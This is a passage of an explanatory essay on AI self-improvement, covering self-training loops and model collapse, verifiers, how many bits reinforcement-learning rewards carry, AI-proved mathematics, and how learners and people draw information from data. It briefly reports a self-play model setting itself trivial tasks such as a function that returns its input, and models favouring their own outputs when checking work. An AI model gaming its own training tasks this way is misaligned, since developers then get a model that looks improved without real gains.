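*C*ₜ did work as an early warning. In the plain loop, it reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. In all six loops, it fell below a tenth of its first-round value between one and four rounds before the peak. Accuracy also rose and then declined with another model, Llama-3.1-8B, where it peaked in round 5, and on programming tasks, where it peaked in round 6.

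The stopping rule ends training once *C*ₜ has stayed below that threshold for two rounds in a row. Average accuracy across the six loops was 46.3% when the rule stopped training and 39.0% at round 15. Stopping when accuracy on held-out problems no longer rose did slightly better, at 47.0%, but that requires problems with known answers, so the measure is most useful when none are available.

### Model collapse and real data

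Researchers had already seen a similar narrowing, usually called model collapse, in models trained to imitate the text or images of earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024. Chance alone can cause it. Suppose a phrase occurs in one of every thousand documents a model writes. A sample of a thousand of those documents will contain no examples about 37% of the time, and a successor that learns only from that sample is unlikely to produce the phrase.

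That result assumes each generation learns mainly from the output of the one before. According to the literature review by Wang and colleagues, later studies found that mixing in real data, or keeping the original data as generated data accumulate, can stabilise training. If all batches are the same size and only one is real, the share of real data shrinks slowly as generated batches are added (1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on). Shares that shrink this slowly were enough in the calculation by Zenil and colleagues.

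Filtering helps too. The same review cites Sophia Xiao Pu and colleagues (2026), who found that deciding which generated tasks enter training matters more for stability than how the loop rewards them. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, removing both the filter and the extra weight on novel examples lowered average mathematics accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. Removing the stopping rule lowered it more, by 2.3 points.

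### When self-play might keep improving

Stopping the loop in time keeps the gains but doesn't add to them. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that a loop can keep improving only if its data contain more learnable structure from one round to the next. They measure this structure with epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues proposed, and set three conditions for the loop.

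One condition is that problems must be easier to set than to solve. For example, a questioner can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors without knowing how to factor the product, so a solver can learn a skill the questioner doesn't need. But as the solver improves, the questioner and the verifier have to improve with it, or the tasks become too easy. In *Absolute Zero*, the model tended to set trivial tasks, such as a function that returns its input.

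The model's capacity must also grow, through more parameters or longer reasoning, because a model of fixed size eventually can't hold any more structure. And the loop has to search for outside material that addresses the model's current weaknesses. Liu and colleagues don't think a fixed library is enough, since the loop would end up reworking the same documents.

Their experiments use three kinds of programming task: predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing a program that fits example inputs and outputs. Writing programs gave by far the most epiplexity. Stronger questioners produced tasks with more epiplexity. As solvers got larger, they found more structure in the same tasks up to a point, then less, which the researchers attribute to the largest solvers memorising the data. When they ran self-play for many rounds, epiplexity rose and fell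 with no steady increase, the solver got worse, and the problems narrowed to a few patterns.

These small experiments support the diagnosis by showing an ordinary loop failing, but none of them trains a loop that meets all three conditions, so the "only" in the title is still an untested argument. Liu and colleagues also concede that some learnable structure may not help with the task, and that their method for exploiting the gap currently works only where answers are easy to check.

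### Why a verifier changes the outcome

A model may be better at recognising right answers than at producing them, just as a person can check a finished sudoku faster than they can solve one. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. A model with this gap can generate many attempts, keep the ones it judges correct and train on those.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the checker. Suppose a share *p* of the solver's answers are right, and the checker accepts right answers with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*. The share of accepted answers that are right is

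*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

With *p* = 20%, *a* = 90% and *b* = 10%, about 69% of the accepted answers are right, so the solver has much better material to learn from. If the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the share stays at 20% and filtering doesn't help. On harder problems, where only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a checker with the same 90% and 10% rates lets through so many wrong answers that fewer than 1% of those it accepts are right. If a checker never accepts a wrong answer, everything it accepts is right, even on these problems. Each success may take a thousand attempts, but more computing power produces more successes.

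*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar failure on "knights and knaves" puzzles. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which from what they say. A four-billion-parameter model improved itself on puzzles with two or three people, but without the true answers it struggled to progress to puzzles with six to eight. A one-billion-parameter model often changed correct solutions into wrong ones when revising them, whereas models with 12 billion parameters or more came closer to what they could achieve with the true answers. A few lines of ordinary code can check a solution to any such puzzle, so an external program could have supplied the checking skill that the small models lacked.

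The gap is also less dependable than the sudoku example suggests. According to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), it depends on the problem's difficulty and on the abilities of both the generator and the checker, and in one study it appeared only after more training. Models tend to favour their own outputs, and correcting themselves without outside feedback can make their answers worse. A model that makes a mistake may well accept the same mistake when it checks, which would make *b* in the formula highest on the problems where the model most needs correction.

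Chen and colleagues rank checking signals by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of its own work at the bottom. They find that the self-improvement reported in the literature is stronger when the signal is more reliable. But even a sound verifier doesn't make the training loop stable. Chen and colleagues describe experiments by Jianzhe Lin (2026) in which a model trained on code that was checked by a genuine pass-or-fail test. Its success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. A verifier keeps wrong answers out of the training data, but the model can still train on a shrinking set of right ones.

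### A new theorem without new measurements

Mathematics has the best checkers. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and in October 2026 it confirmed a result that mathematicians had sought for 35 years. The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, is that even when a wave focuses very sharply, it does so only briefly, so the focusing at a typical moment is much weaker than in the worst case.

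OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the company's AI had proved the conjecture. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese news site DoNews, reported that OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and the Lean version a day later. The proof covers every dimension, whereas people had managed only two, and depends on a new auxiliary equation the model constructed. It also settles two other central problems of analysis, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture.

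This result required no measurements of waves. Like perfect play in Go, the theorem follows from rules people already had, but nobody knew it until the model did the reasoning. This is strong evidence that an AI can discover something new without new observations, but not that a self-training loop can run indefinitely, because finding a proof is different from training on one's own proofs.

For an earlier group of ten results, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the checker, Lean, confirmed arguments that were already finished. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model wrote the Lean versions only after that. In a much larger release on 6 October, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to OpenAI's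 *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 results in that release, from about 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model. If a model trained on its attempts at all 4,000 without any way to tell which had worked, it would train mostly on failures. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, repeats the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Human experts still have to spend time checking which unformalized results are correct.

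People also contributed the problems. Lean can verify that a proof of a formal statement is valid, but not that the statement expresses what mathematicians wanted to know or that the question was worth asking. The problems and these judgments contain much less information than the proofs, but the whole project depended on them.

### Restarting a stalled loop

Every loop that Wang and colleagues ran stalled, after peaking between the fourth and ninth rounds. This included loops designed to bring in true answers, human responses or a Python interpreter. The models were small, with four to eight billion parameters, and larger ones may keep improving for longer because they check their own work better. These experiments show no sign of a loop speeding up.

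A modest amount of outside material restarted a loop that had stopped. When their full method reached its stopping point, Wang and colleagues gave the model new problems from public mathematics collections without the solutions, so it still had to generate and judge its own answers. Average mathematics accuracy rose from 53.6% to 55.7%. The best results came from problems that were new to the loop and resembled the ones the model had been getting wrong. Wang and colleagues added the problems before the decline set in, so the experiment doesn't show whether new problems can restore a model that has already lost part of its range.

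New problems help a model that has run out of things to practise, but they do little for one whose most common answer is consistently wrong. That model needs correct answers or an outside check. If people write those answers, human knowledge may limit how far the model can improve.

A stall of this kind limits how much a loop can improve using one supply of outside material, but not how fast it improves. When new problems are plentiful and a machine can check the answers, as in programming and much of mathematics, a developer can restart the loop immediately, and its speed depends mostly on computing power.

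## How many bits each kind of training signal carries

A reliable checker can keep a training loop going, but each check may provide very little information. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and gets back only a pass or a fail receives at most one bit. In pretraining, it would see the right next token 10,000 times over the same length of text. Companies still rely on RL for much of the programming and reasoning ability that AI research needs, though it would be a very slow way to improve a model if the number of bits set the pace of learning.

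Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, breaks the comparison into two factors:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

In pretraining, a sample is one token, and in RL it is one rollout. RL yields few samples per FLOP because the model has to generate thousands of tokens for each one, and generating text also uses a chip less efficiently than reading it. Patel thinks people have paid too little attention to bits per sample.

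### Seeing the answer and getting a grade

Suppose the right answer to a question is a single token, and the model has a probability *p* of producing it. In pretraining the model sees the answer, which gives it −log₂ *p* bits. In RL it guesses and learns only whether the guess was right. On average, that gives it at most the binary entropy of *p*:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

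A pass carries −log₂ *p* bits but happens only a fraction *p* of the time. When *p* is small, a fail carries almost no information, like the "no" to the question about the Eiffel Tower.

| Chance of a right answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from a pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |

When a model succeeds on 1 in 1,000 attempts, the correct answer carries nearly 900 times as many bits as the grade. At that rate, a batch of 500 attempts will contain no success about 61% of the time, so most updates teach the model almost nothing and a few change it a lot.

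The formulas are not quite comparable. At *p* = 0.9 they give 0.15 bits for the answer and 0.47 for the grade, which can't be right, since anyone who sees the answer can grade the guess. Readers of Patel's essay found that the discrepancy arises because −log₂ *p* describes one outcome, while *H*(*p*) is an average over outcomes. If a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, seeing the right one provides 1.49 bits on average, while a grade on a guess drawn from the same probabilities provides 0.91. So on average a grade never carries more information than the answer, though the gap is small when the model is already fairly good.

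Patel also argues that models spend most of their training at pass rates so low that grades carry almost no information. This assumes that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same computing power, so going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes as much as going from 1 in 10 to near certainty. Some readers objected that scaling laws describe falling error, not a rising pass rate. If each tenfold cut in errors takes the same computing power, a model spends little of its training at pass rates near zero. Under either assumption, the problem remains for long tasks that a model can hardly ever complete.

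### Where the one-bit ceiling comes from

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* derives the information limit for policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of RL for language models. These methods give each rollout an "advantage", which in GRPO, the common version, is the rollout's score minus the average score of several attempts at the same problem. The training program works out which change to the parameters would make the rollout more likely, then multiplies that change by the advantage.

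The change depends only on the model and what it wrote, so it holds no new information about what the grader rewards. All of that has to come through the advantage. If *G* is the resulting update and *R* is the grader's unknown scoring rule, the data processing inequality gives

I(*G*; *R* | history) ≤ *H*(advantage)

Here *H*(advantage) is the average number of bits gained by learning the advantage. With a pass-or-fail score, that is about one bit per rollout, regardless of the model's size or the rollout's length. If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The lab notes that the limit may apply only to policy gradients, since a method that also trained the model to predict what it observes could extract more bits.

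The totals are small. One of the lab's runs, with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each, could supply at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, involved 5.3 million attempts, which at the same rate could supply at most about two-thirds of a megabyte.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calculates how little information reinforcement learning provides per token on long tasks. Late in pretraining, each token still offers a model about 3 bits. Reasoning rollouts often ran to more than 10,000 tokens, and a one-bit reward spread over 10,000 tokens provides 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less. For agents that use a million tokens on a task, the gap is more than a millionfold. A model training on month-long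 projects would wait a month for the one bit each project provides.

A company can run thousands of such projects in parallel, so the total number of bits depends mostly on how much computing power it will pay for. But each project still takes a month, so if each generation of models has to learn from these projects, the generation time is at least a month.

Ord is cautious about the millionfold figure because it compares upper limits, and a model may learn much less than the limit allows. Pretraining's total also includes bits of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web forum. Ord's best guess is that the shortage of bits in RL limits the breadth of a model's abilities more than their depth. RL can make a model far better than people at one game, but DeepMind found that training on one Atari game usually made it harder for the system to learn another.

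### How RL has scaled

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord looked for signs of this inefficiency in published results. When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, each covering a hundredfold increase in computing power. One showed the effect of more RL training, and the other showed the effect of more inference, or letting the finished model think for longer. The extra inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, but the extra RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL would need a 10,000-fold increase to match a hundredfold increase in inference. The training curve for o1 and its successor o3 is roughly consistent with this, rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

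Ord then estimated what it would take to make another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times more pretraining. Earlier work suggests that inference would have to grow about 1,000-fold for the same gain, so RL would have to grow about a millionfold. Scaling RL had looked cheap only because RL started so small. A tenfold increase from 1% of the cost of pretraining to 10% raises the total cost by less than a tenth. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning before cheap scaling ended.

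Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the evidence is thin, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and the slopes are based on a handful of points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one study of RL scaling, an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although at much smaller scales than o1. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's 10,000-fold increase to a hundredfold one, because the slope is in the exponent.

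Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, agrees with Ord that RL helps largely by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, which makes each use of a model cost more. But Epoch estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold each year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December.

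The charts don't establish that a shortage of bits caused the slow scaling, and Ord says only that the two are consistent. A poor choice of training tasks could produce a similar slope, and Epoch AI thinks better and more varied tasks have probably improved the slope since.

### Few bits that all concern the task

The first gains from RL often come quickly, whatever happens over many orders of magnitude. In July 2026, Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who had at first accepted reasoning like Ord's, considered why. RL can take a strong language model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred or a few thousand steps. Large gains sometimes appear within ten steps, while ten steps of pretraining achieve practically nothing. If each RL step used 512 rollouts, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did, ten steps would supply at most 5,120 bits.

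Millidge argues that the data cannot explain why RL does better than its bit count suggests. Training on a model's own successful rollouts as in pretraining, with a correction at every token, draws far more bits from the same text than RL does. Judged by bits alone, it should easily beat RL, but Millidge says it does worse in practice.

Pretraining and RL also differ in their objectives. Pretraining adjusts the model to predict every token. Most tokens have little to do with whether the model completes a particular task, so only a small part of each update helps with that task. An RL score measures only success at the task. In Millidge's terms, pretraining supplies a huge number of bits with a low signal-to-noise ratio, while RL supplies a few bits that are nearly all signal.

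The same idea may explain the speed. Late in pretraining, noise in the updates keeps the model from learning finer patterns. When developers reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, some of the noise averages out and the loss drops suddenly. Millidge suggests that RL produces a similar gain in precision, but only on one kind of task. This would also explain why the resulting models improve a lot on the tasks a company trained for and only a little elsewhere.

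Millidge accepts the arithmetic of bits per sample. RL can only make changes that need few bits, so it works when the model is already close to the desired behaviour, and it could not teach a model language from scratch. Companies therefore often add "mid-training", which is next-token training on text that resembles the target task, until the model succeeds often enough for its scores to vary.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers a world with *n* states and *m* possible actions in each, where at first every set of rules for moving between states is equally likely. The best policy then carries exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits about the world, which is two million bits for a million states and four actions. A learner that started from nothing and received only a pass or fail for each attempt would need at least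 two million attempts, and far more if it failed nearly all of them. A pretrained model doesn't start from nothing, because it has already learned much of what it needs about the world from text.

### How well the explanation holds up

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far, because it measures how small a change to a model can be and still improve its mathematics. The researchers froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7.6 billion parameters, and trained only 13 new numbers. Fixed random matrices spread the effect of these numbers through the network. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

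Training 13 numbers with RL raised accuracy on grade-school word problems from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers on worked solutions reached only 83%. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95% and supervised training reached 84%. The exact size of the gain is uncertain, because the same model starts at 88% on these problems in another comparison, which takes its baseline from earlier work. In that comparison, training 13 numbers raised the average over six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training the whole model raised it to 55.2%.

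Morris and colleagues explain this in much the same way Millidge would. Over many attempts, whatever helps the model succeed correlates with high scores and adds up, while everything else cancels out. A worked solution doesn't show which of its tokens matter, so supervised training has to store both useful and incidental information, which takes more than 208 bits.

Morris and colleagues also raise the possibility that the model already knew the mathematics and the 13 numbers only changed its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. The experiments covered only mathematics, and small updates worked well only on larger models. Llama models responded much less than Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems in pretraining. This explanation is largely compatible with Millidge's account, which also says that RL makes small changes to an already capable model. But it implies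 that a large gain from few bits is as much evidence about what the model already contained as about RL.

Millidge calls the argument speculative and does not measure the signal-to-noise ratio. Models may also learn poorly from their own rollouts for another reason. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports that training Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered answers made it worse at following instructions. The lab suggests that every finite batch differs a little from what the model would write on average, so each update moves the model slightly away from its old behaviour, and the errors build up. If so, some of the damage comes from this drift rather than from irrelevant tokens obscuring relevant ones.

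### Getting more out of each rollout

The simplest way to get more bits per rollout is to choose tasks that the model passes about half the time. Self-play does this automatically, because an equally strong opponent wins about half the games. R-Zero does it by giving its questioner the highest reward for problems that split the solver's answers evenly. This brings the yield close to, but never above, one bit per rollout. AlphaZero also learned from the moves its search chose, which carry much more information. One of Patel's readers estimated that this signal carried hundreds of bits per game in the earlier AlphaGo.

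Scoring individual steps can help when the final score carries too little information. *STRIDE* (2026) points out that attempts with completely different errors all get the same zero, which doesn't show where or why the reasoning failed. It uses written feedback on each step instead. *EP-GRPO* (2026) computes a per-token signal that is available even when every attempt at a problem gets the same score. It uses no additional grader, so it makes better use of the existing score without adding outside information.

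Programs often produce more detailed feedback anyway. When code crashes, the computer reports the line and the type of error, and ordinary RL discards all of this except the fail. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, found a way to use it. The model first attempts a problem. The same model then rereads its attempt with the error message in view, and perhaps also a correct solution from another attempt. Each token gets a score equal to the logarithm of

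(its probability with the feedback) / (its probability without it)

If the message cuts a token's probability from 40% to 10%, training makes that token less likely, and tokens that the message doesn't affect stay about as likely as before.

On competitive programming problems, an eight-billion-parameter model scored 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the generated attempts. The method still beat GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token scores into one number per attempt, which removed the detail about where the mistake was. This suggests that the feedback's content helped, as well as its precision. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse with this method than with GRPO, presumably because it couldn't make good use of the error messages.

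The same experiments include an apparent exception to Millidge's claim about supervised training. When the model trained on successful solutions it had written with access to the feedback, it scored 42.7%, slightly above GRPO. However, those solutions used information that GRPO never received and required twice as many generations as the main method.

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's probabilities for every token. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with RL for 70 steps, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation. In the Qwen3 technical report, a model distilled from a larger teacher scored 74.4% on AIME 2024 after 1,800 GPU hours, while one trained with RL scored 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours.

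Distillation copies a strategy that another model has already found. Thinking Machines Lab thinks RL spends most of its computation on finding strategies, by trying small variations on what already works. The strongest model has no stronger model to copy, so it still has to search for strategies. Distillation can then pass what it finds to other models with little computation, which shortens part of each cycle of self-improvement but not the search.

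### What a bit is worth

Feedback that can carry more bits doesn't necessarily improve a model proportionately more. In *LLM-as-a-Coach*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) replaced a score from 1 to 10 with up to 1,024 tokens of written advice. The score can carry 3.3 bits and the advice up to 17,600, over 5,000 times as many. Qwen3-8B, acting as its own coach, improved from 78.1 to 80.0 on a test of everyday requests, compared with 79.2 for ordinary RL. In one of the other comparisons, ordinary RL did better. Ye and colleagues warn that the capacity of the text doesn't measure how much it teaches, since most possible strings of 1,024 tokens are gibberish and good advice is often repetitive.

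Two training signals that carry the same number of bits can also differ in how much they help. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model in several ways from a limited supply of checked mathematics problems. RL on the small model itself gave 75.9% on a standard test. Using the problems for RL on a larger teacher, then distilling the teacher into the small model, gave 79.3%. Distilling the teacher before its RL did worse than RL on the small model, even though the teacher gave guidance on every token both before and after its RL. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues note that it is still unclear when such guidance helps and when it harms.

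Theorists can calculate how much information a reward requires when they specify the whole problem. In one simple decision problem in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026), each unit of expected reward requires at least two nats, or about 2.9 bits. Outside such models, the amount depends on what the learner already knows and can work out. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) assumes that a learner may be unable to use information it has received, and measures this gap by how many additional checks the learner needs. In an older tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), efficiency also depends on which information an agent seeks and what it retains.

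The capability a model gains per bit therefore varies. Counting bits can show that a model won't learn a language from pass-or-fail scores alone in a few thousand attempts, but not that a capable model will improve slowly, because 208 well-chosen bits were enough to raise one model's average score by about ten percentage points.

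## How much a learner can draw from a fixed amount of data

Two learners can learn at very different speeds from the same data. One may start with better expectations, like a player of twenty questions who knows that the answer is one of a thousand objects rather than a million. It may also learn more from each observation.

### The ideal learner

A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a probability, and its prior is the set of probabilities it has before seeing any data. After each observation, it multiplies every hypothesis's probability by how likely that hypothesis made the observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and the learner considers these equally likely. Every toss that comes up heads halves the odds that the coin is fair. After ten heads in a row, those odds are about one to a thousand.

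A hypothesis with a prior probability of *p* needs about log₂(1/*p*) bits of evidence in its favour before it becomes a serious candidate. A better prior therefore reduces the data a learner needs by an amount we can calculate. If one learner gives the truth a prior probability of one in a thousand and another gives it one in a billion, the first needs about 20 fewer bits. A learner that gives the truth a prior probability of zero can't learn it from any amount of data.

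In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, proposed a prior that includes every hypothesis a computer can express. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts the data, and a program *L* bits long gets a weight of 2^(−*L*), so simpler explanations start with more weight. With this prior, a learner would need only about 8,000 bits of relevant evidence, a thousandth of the size of a one-megabyte photograph, to find a set of laws that fits into a kilobyte.

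### The falling apple

Yudkowsky used this ideal in a 2008 story, *That Alien Message*, to argue that people learn far less from their senses than they could. In the story, stars begin to flicker, sending Earth one bit per second for about a month and a half. The 4,194,304 bits form a single picture from a universe with different physics, and the next picture arrives ten years later. The people in the story are much cleverer than real people, and they use the long gaps between pictures to work out the other universe's laws. They eventually outwit the senders, for whom the exchange has taken three days.

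Yudkowsky accepts that one bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, but he thinks people wrongly assume that any such limit must be close to what they are used to. In his best-known example, a superintelligent Bayesian learner watches a falling apple through a webcam. He says it would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

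The story also contains some evidence for the other side. After the first picture, the scientists spend ten years narrowing the field to two theories, but they cannot decide between them until the first 128 bits of the second picture arrive.

Real learners also have limited computing power, and Solomonoff's method requires an infinite amount. There are 2^100 programs that are 100 bits long, and a computer that tested a billion billion of them per second would take about 40,000 years to test them all. Even a one-kilobyte program is much longer, at 8,000 bits. A real learner has to find good hypotheses while examining almost none of the possible ones, and nobody knows how close to the ideal a physical machine could get.

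It is also hard to say what the prior should be. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so general relativity might take a few lines in a language with curved geometry built in and many pages in another. The laws of physics do not predict pixels by themselves, so a complete hypothesis also has to describe the camera, the apple, the planet below it and the way light from the scene becomes an image. These details may take far more bits than the laws, so the learner might prefer a theory with worse physics but a simpler account of the picture.

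In 2023 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal objected that too many theories would fit the frames equally well. The learner would learn a great deal from the first few frames, perhaps including that objects exist and move in three dimensions. But after 2,000 frames of falling apples, the next one would add almost nothing. The learner would know that apples accelerate downwards at a constant rate, and many theories explain that. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an invisible mass about 25 orders of magnitude greater than anything in the picture.

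Two apples in the same frame would even seem to count against Newton, because they don't visibly attract each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, the force between them is less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured such forces in the eighteenth century, but he needed a purpose-built balance, very heavy lead balls and an enclosure to keep out the wind. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's took even more precise observations, including measurements of a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. titotal also tricked readers by using computer graphics for the post's pictures of an apple and some grass, and the software that made them contained neither theory of gravity.

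Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky claims that the learner would think of general relativity, while titotal mostly argues that it would have no good reason to believe the theory, and concedes that Yudkowsky's passage can be read in more than one way. Thinking of the right theory early is still useful, because the learner can use it to choose the next experiment. titotal agrees that an AI given the same experimental results could work out the laws of physics far faster than people did.

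### Ten bits per second

People show what a physical learner can do with a modest amount of data, though they are nothing like ideal Bayesian learners. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses existing studies and competition records to estimate that human behaviour, perception and thought all run at about 10 bits per second.

| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
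|---|---|---|---|
| Typing at 120 words a minute | 600 characters at about 1 bit each | 60 seconds | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 18 |
| Memorising random binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 5 |

The typist gets only one bit per character because a reader of English can often guess the next letter. For the cube and the cards, the information is the logarithm of the number of possible arrangements. A pack of 52 cards has about 2^226 possible orders, so its order carries about 226 bits.

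Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in at least one gigabit per second, 100 million times the information rate of behaviour. They base this on the cones, the cells in the eye that detect colour. A single cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, and each eye has about six million of them, which gives 1.6 gigabits per second for one eye.

These two numbers measure different things, so the gap between them may be smaller than it looks. The gigabit figure is a capacity, and neighbouring cones often carry nearly the same signal. The retina compresses that signal at least tenfold before it leaves the eye. The lower number depends on what counts as behaviour. For example, Zheng and Meister treat small differences in how hard a typist strikes the keys as noise, since they don't matter to the task.

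A more serious criticism is that people may learn a great deal without being aware of it. Zheng and Meister answer with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. If the kittens' brains learned that lines occur within a range of 40 degrees instead of 360, they gained only about three bits. The calculation works for a simple statistic, but it is less clear that it covers learning to recognise a thousand faces or to catch a ball. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that the general idea of extensive unconscious learning can't really be disproved, because an experimenter can find out what an animal knows only through its behaviour.

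Some of their colleagues at the California Institute of Technology also have doubts. Neith reports in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* that the economist Colin Camerer suspects the experiments don't show everything the inner brain can do, and wants researchers to study much more complicated tasks. Meister told Neith that fast unconscious learning is possible in principle, but that he knows of no proven case.

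If 10 bits per second is roughly right, a person awake for sixteen hours a day takes in about 5 billion bits, or less than 0.7 gigabytes, by the age of 25. That is enough to produce a trained physicist. An ordinary connection of 100 megabits per second could download the same amount in under a minute. So a low rate of incoming information does not prevent a learner from becoming very capable, provided the information is the right kind. However, the person's brain picked those bits out of a much larger stream, and that selection is a large part of what a good learner does.

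### What people and language models learn from

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as people do. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million words in thirty years. If each word counts as one token, Davidson's estimate implies that a model learns from about 33 trillion to 330 trillion tokens.

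The size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as human data. Storing a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, so 100 trillion training tokens come to about 1.7 quadrillion bits. A person whose senses deliver a gigabit per second receives several hundred times as much data as the model over thirty years of waking life. If only 10 bits per second of that input count, the model receives about 270,000 times as much as the person, which happens to match Davidson's estimate.

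Neither count is obviously right. People born blind learn to speak and reason well, so most of the visual stream can't be essential for that. But a child also chooses what to look at, handles objects and asks questions, and a model in pretraining does none of these things. A model also learns law, medicine and dozens of languages from its trillions of tokens, which is more than any person knows. Some of the extra data goes toward that breadth, so the gap overstates how many more examples a model needs to learn any one skill.

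### What evolution could pass on

One explanation for the gap is that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to shape the brain, so a newborn may begin with an excellent prior. A model starts with random parameters and has to learn everything from its training data. If this is right, a fair comparison would add evolution's "data" to the child's.

The genome limits how much evolution could pass on this way. It has about 3 billion bases, each of which is one of four chemical letters and so holds 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister point out that the amount available for the brain must be much lower, because only a small fraction of the bases encode genes and not all of those genes are active in the brain. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons, and describing the strength of each one takes about 5 bits. Even if the entire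 genome were used to describe connections, it could specify fewer than one in 80,000 of them individually.

So evolution can't have given people anything like the parameters of a trained model, which may take up terabytes. It could still have given them a good learning algorithm, a rough plan of the brain, and some instincts about what to pay attention to. A short description can take the place of a lot of data, as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero.

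Human abilities also suggest that evolution gave people a general method of learning. Davidson notes that evolution shaped the human learning algorithm for hunting on the savannah, yet people can use the same algorithm to learn string theory. Reading and algebra are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them specifically. He therefore treats people as proof that an algorithm can learn from as little data as people use, and expects that AI researchers, human or artificial, could find one.

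The size of the genome doesn't show how hard that would be, because finding even a short algorithm can take an enormous search. Evolution took countless trials, each lasting an animal's lifetime. AI researchers can work deliberately and measure their results, so they shouldn't need as many trials, but nobody knows how many they will need.

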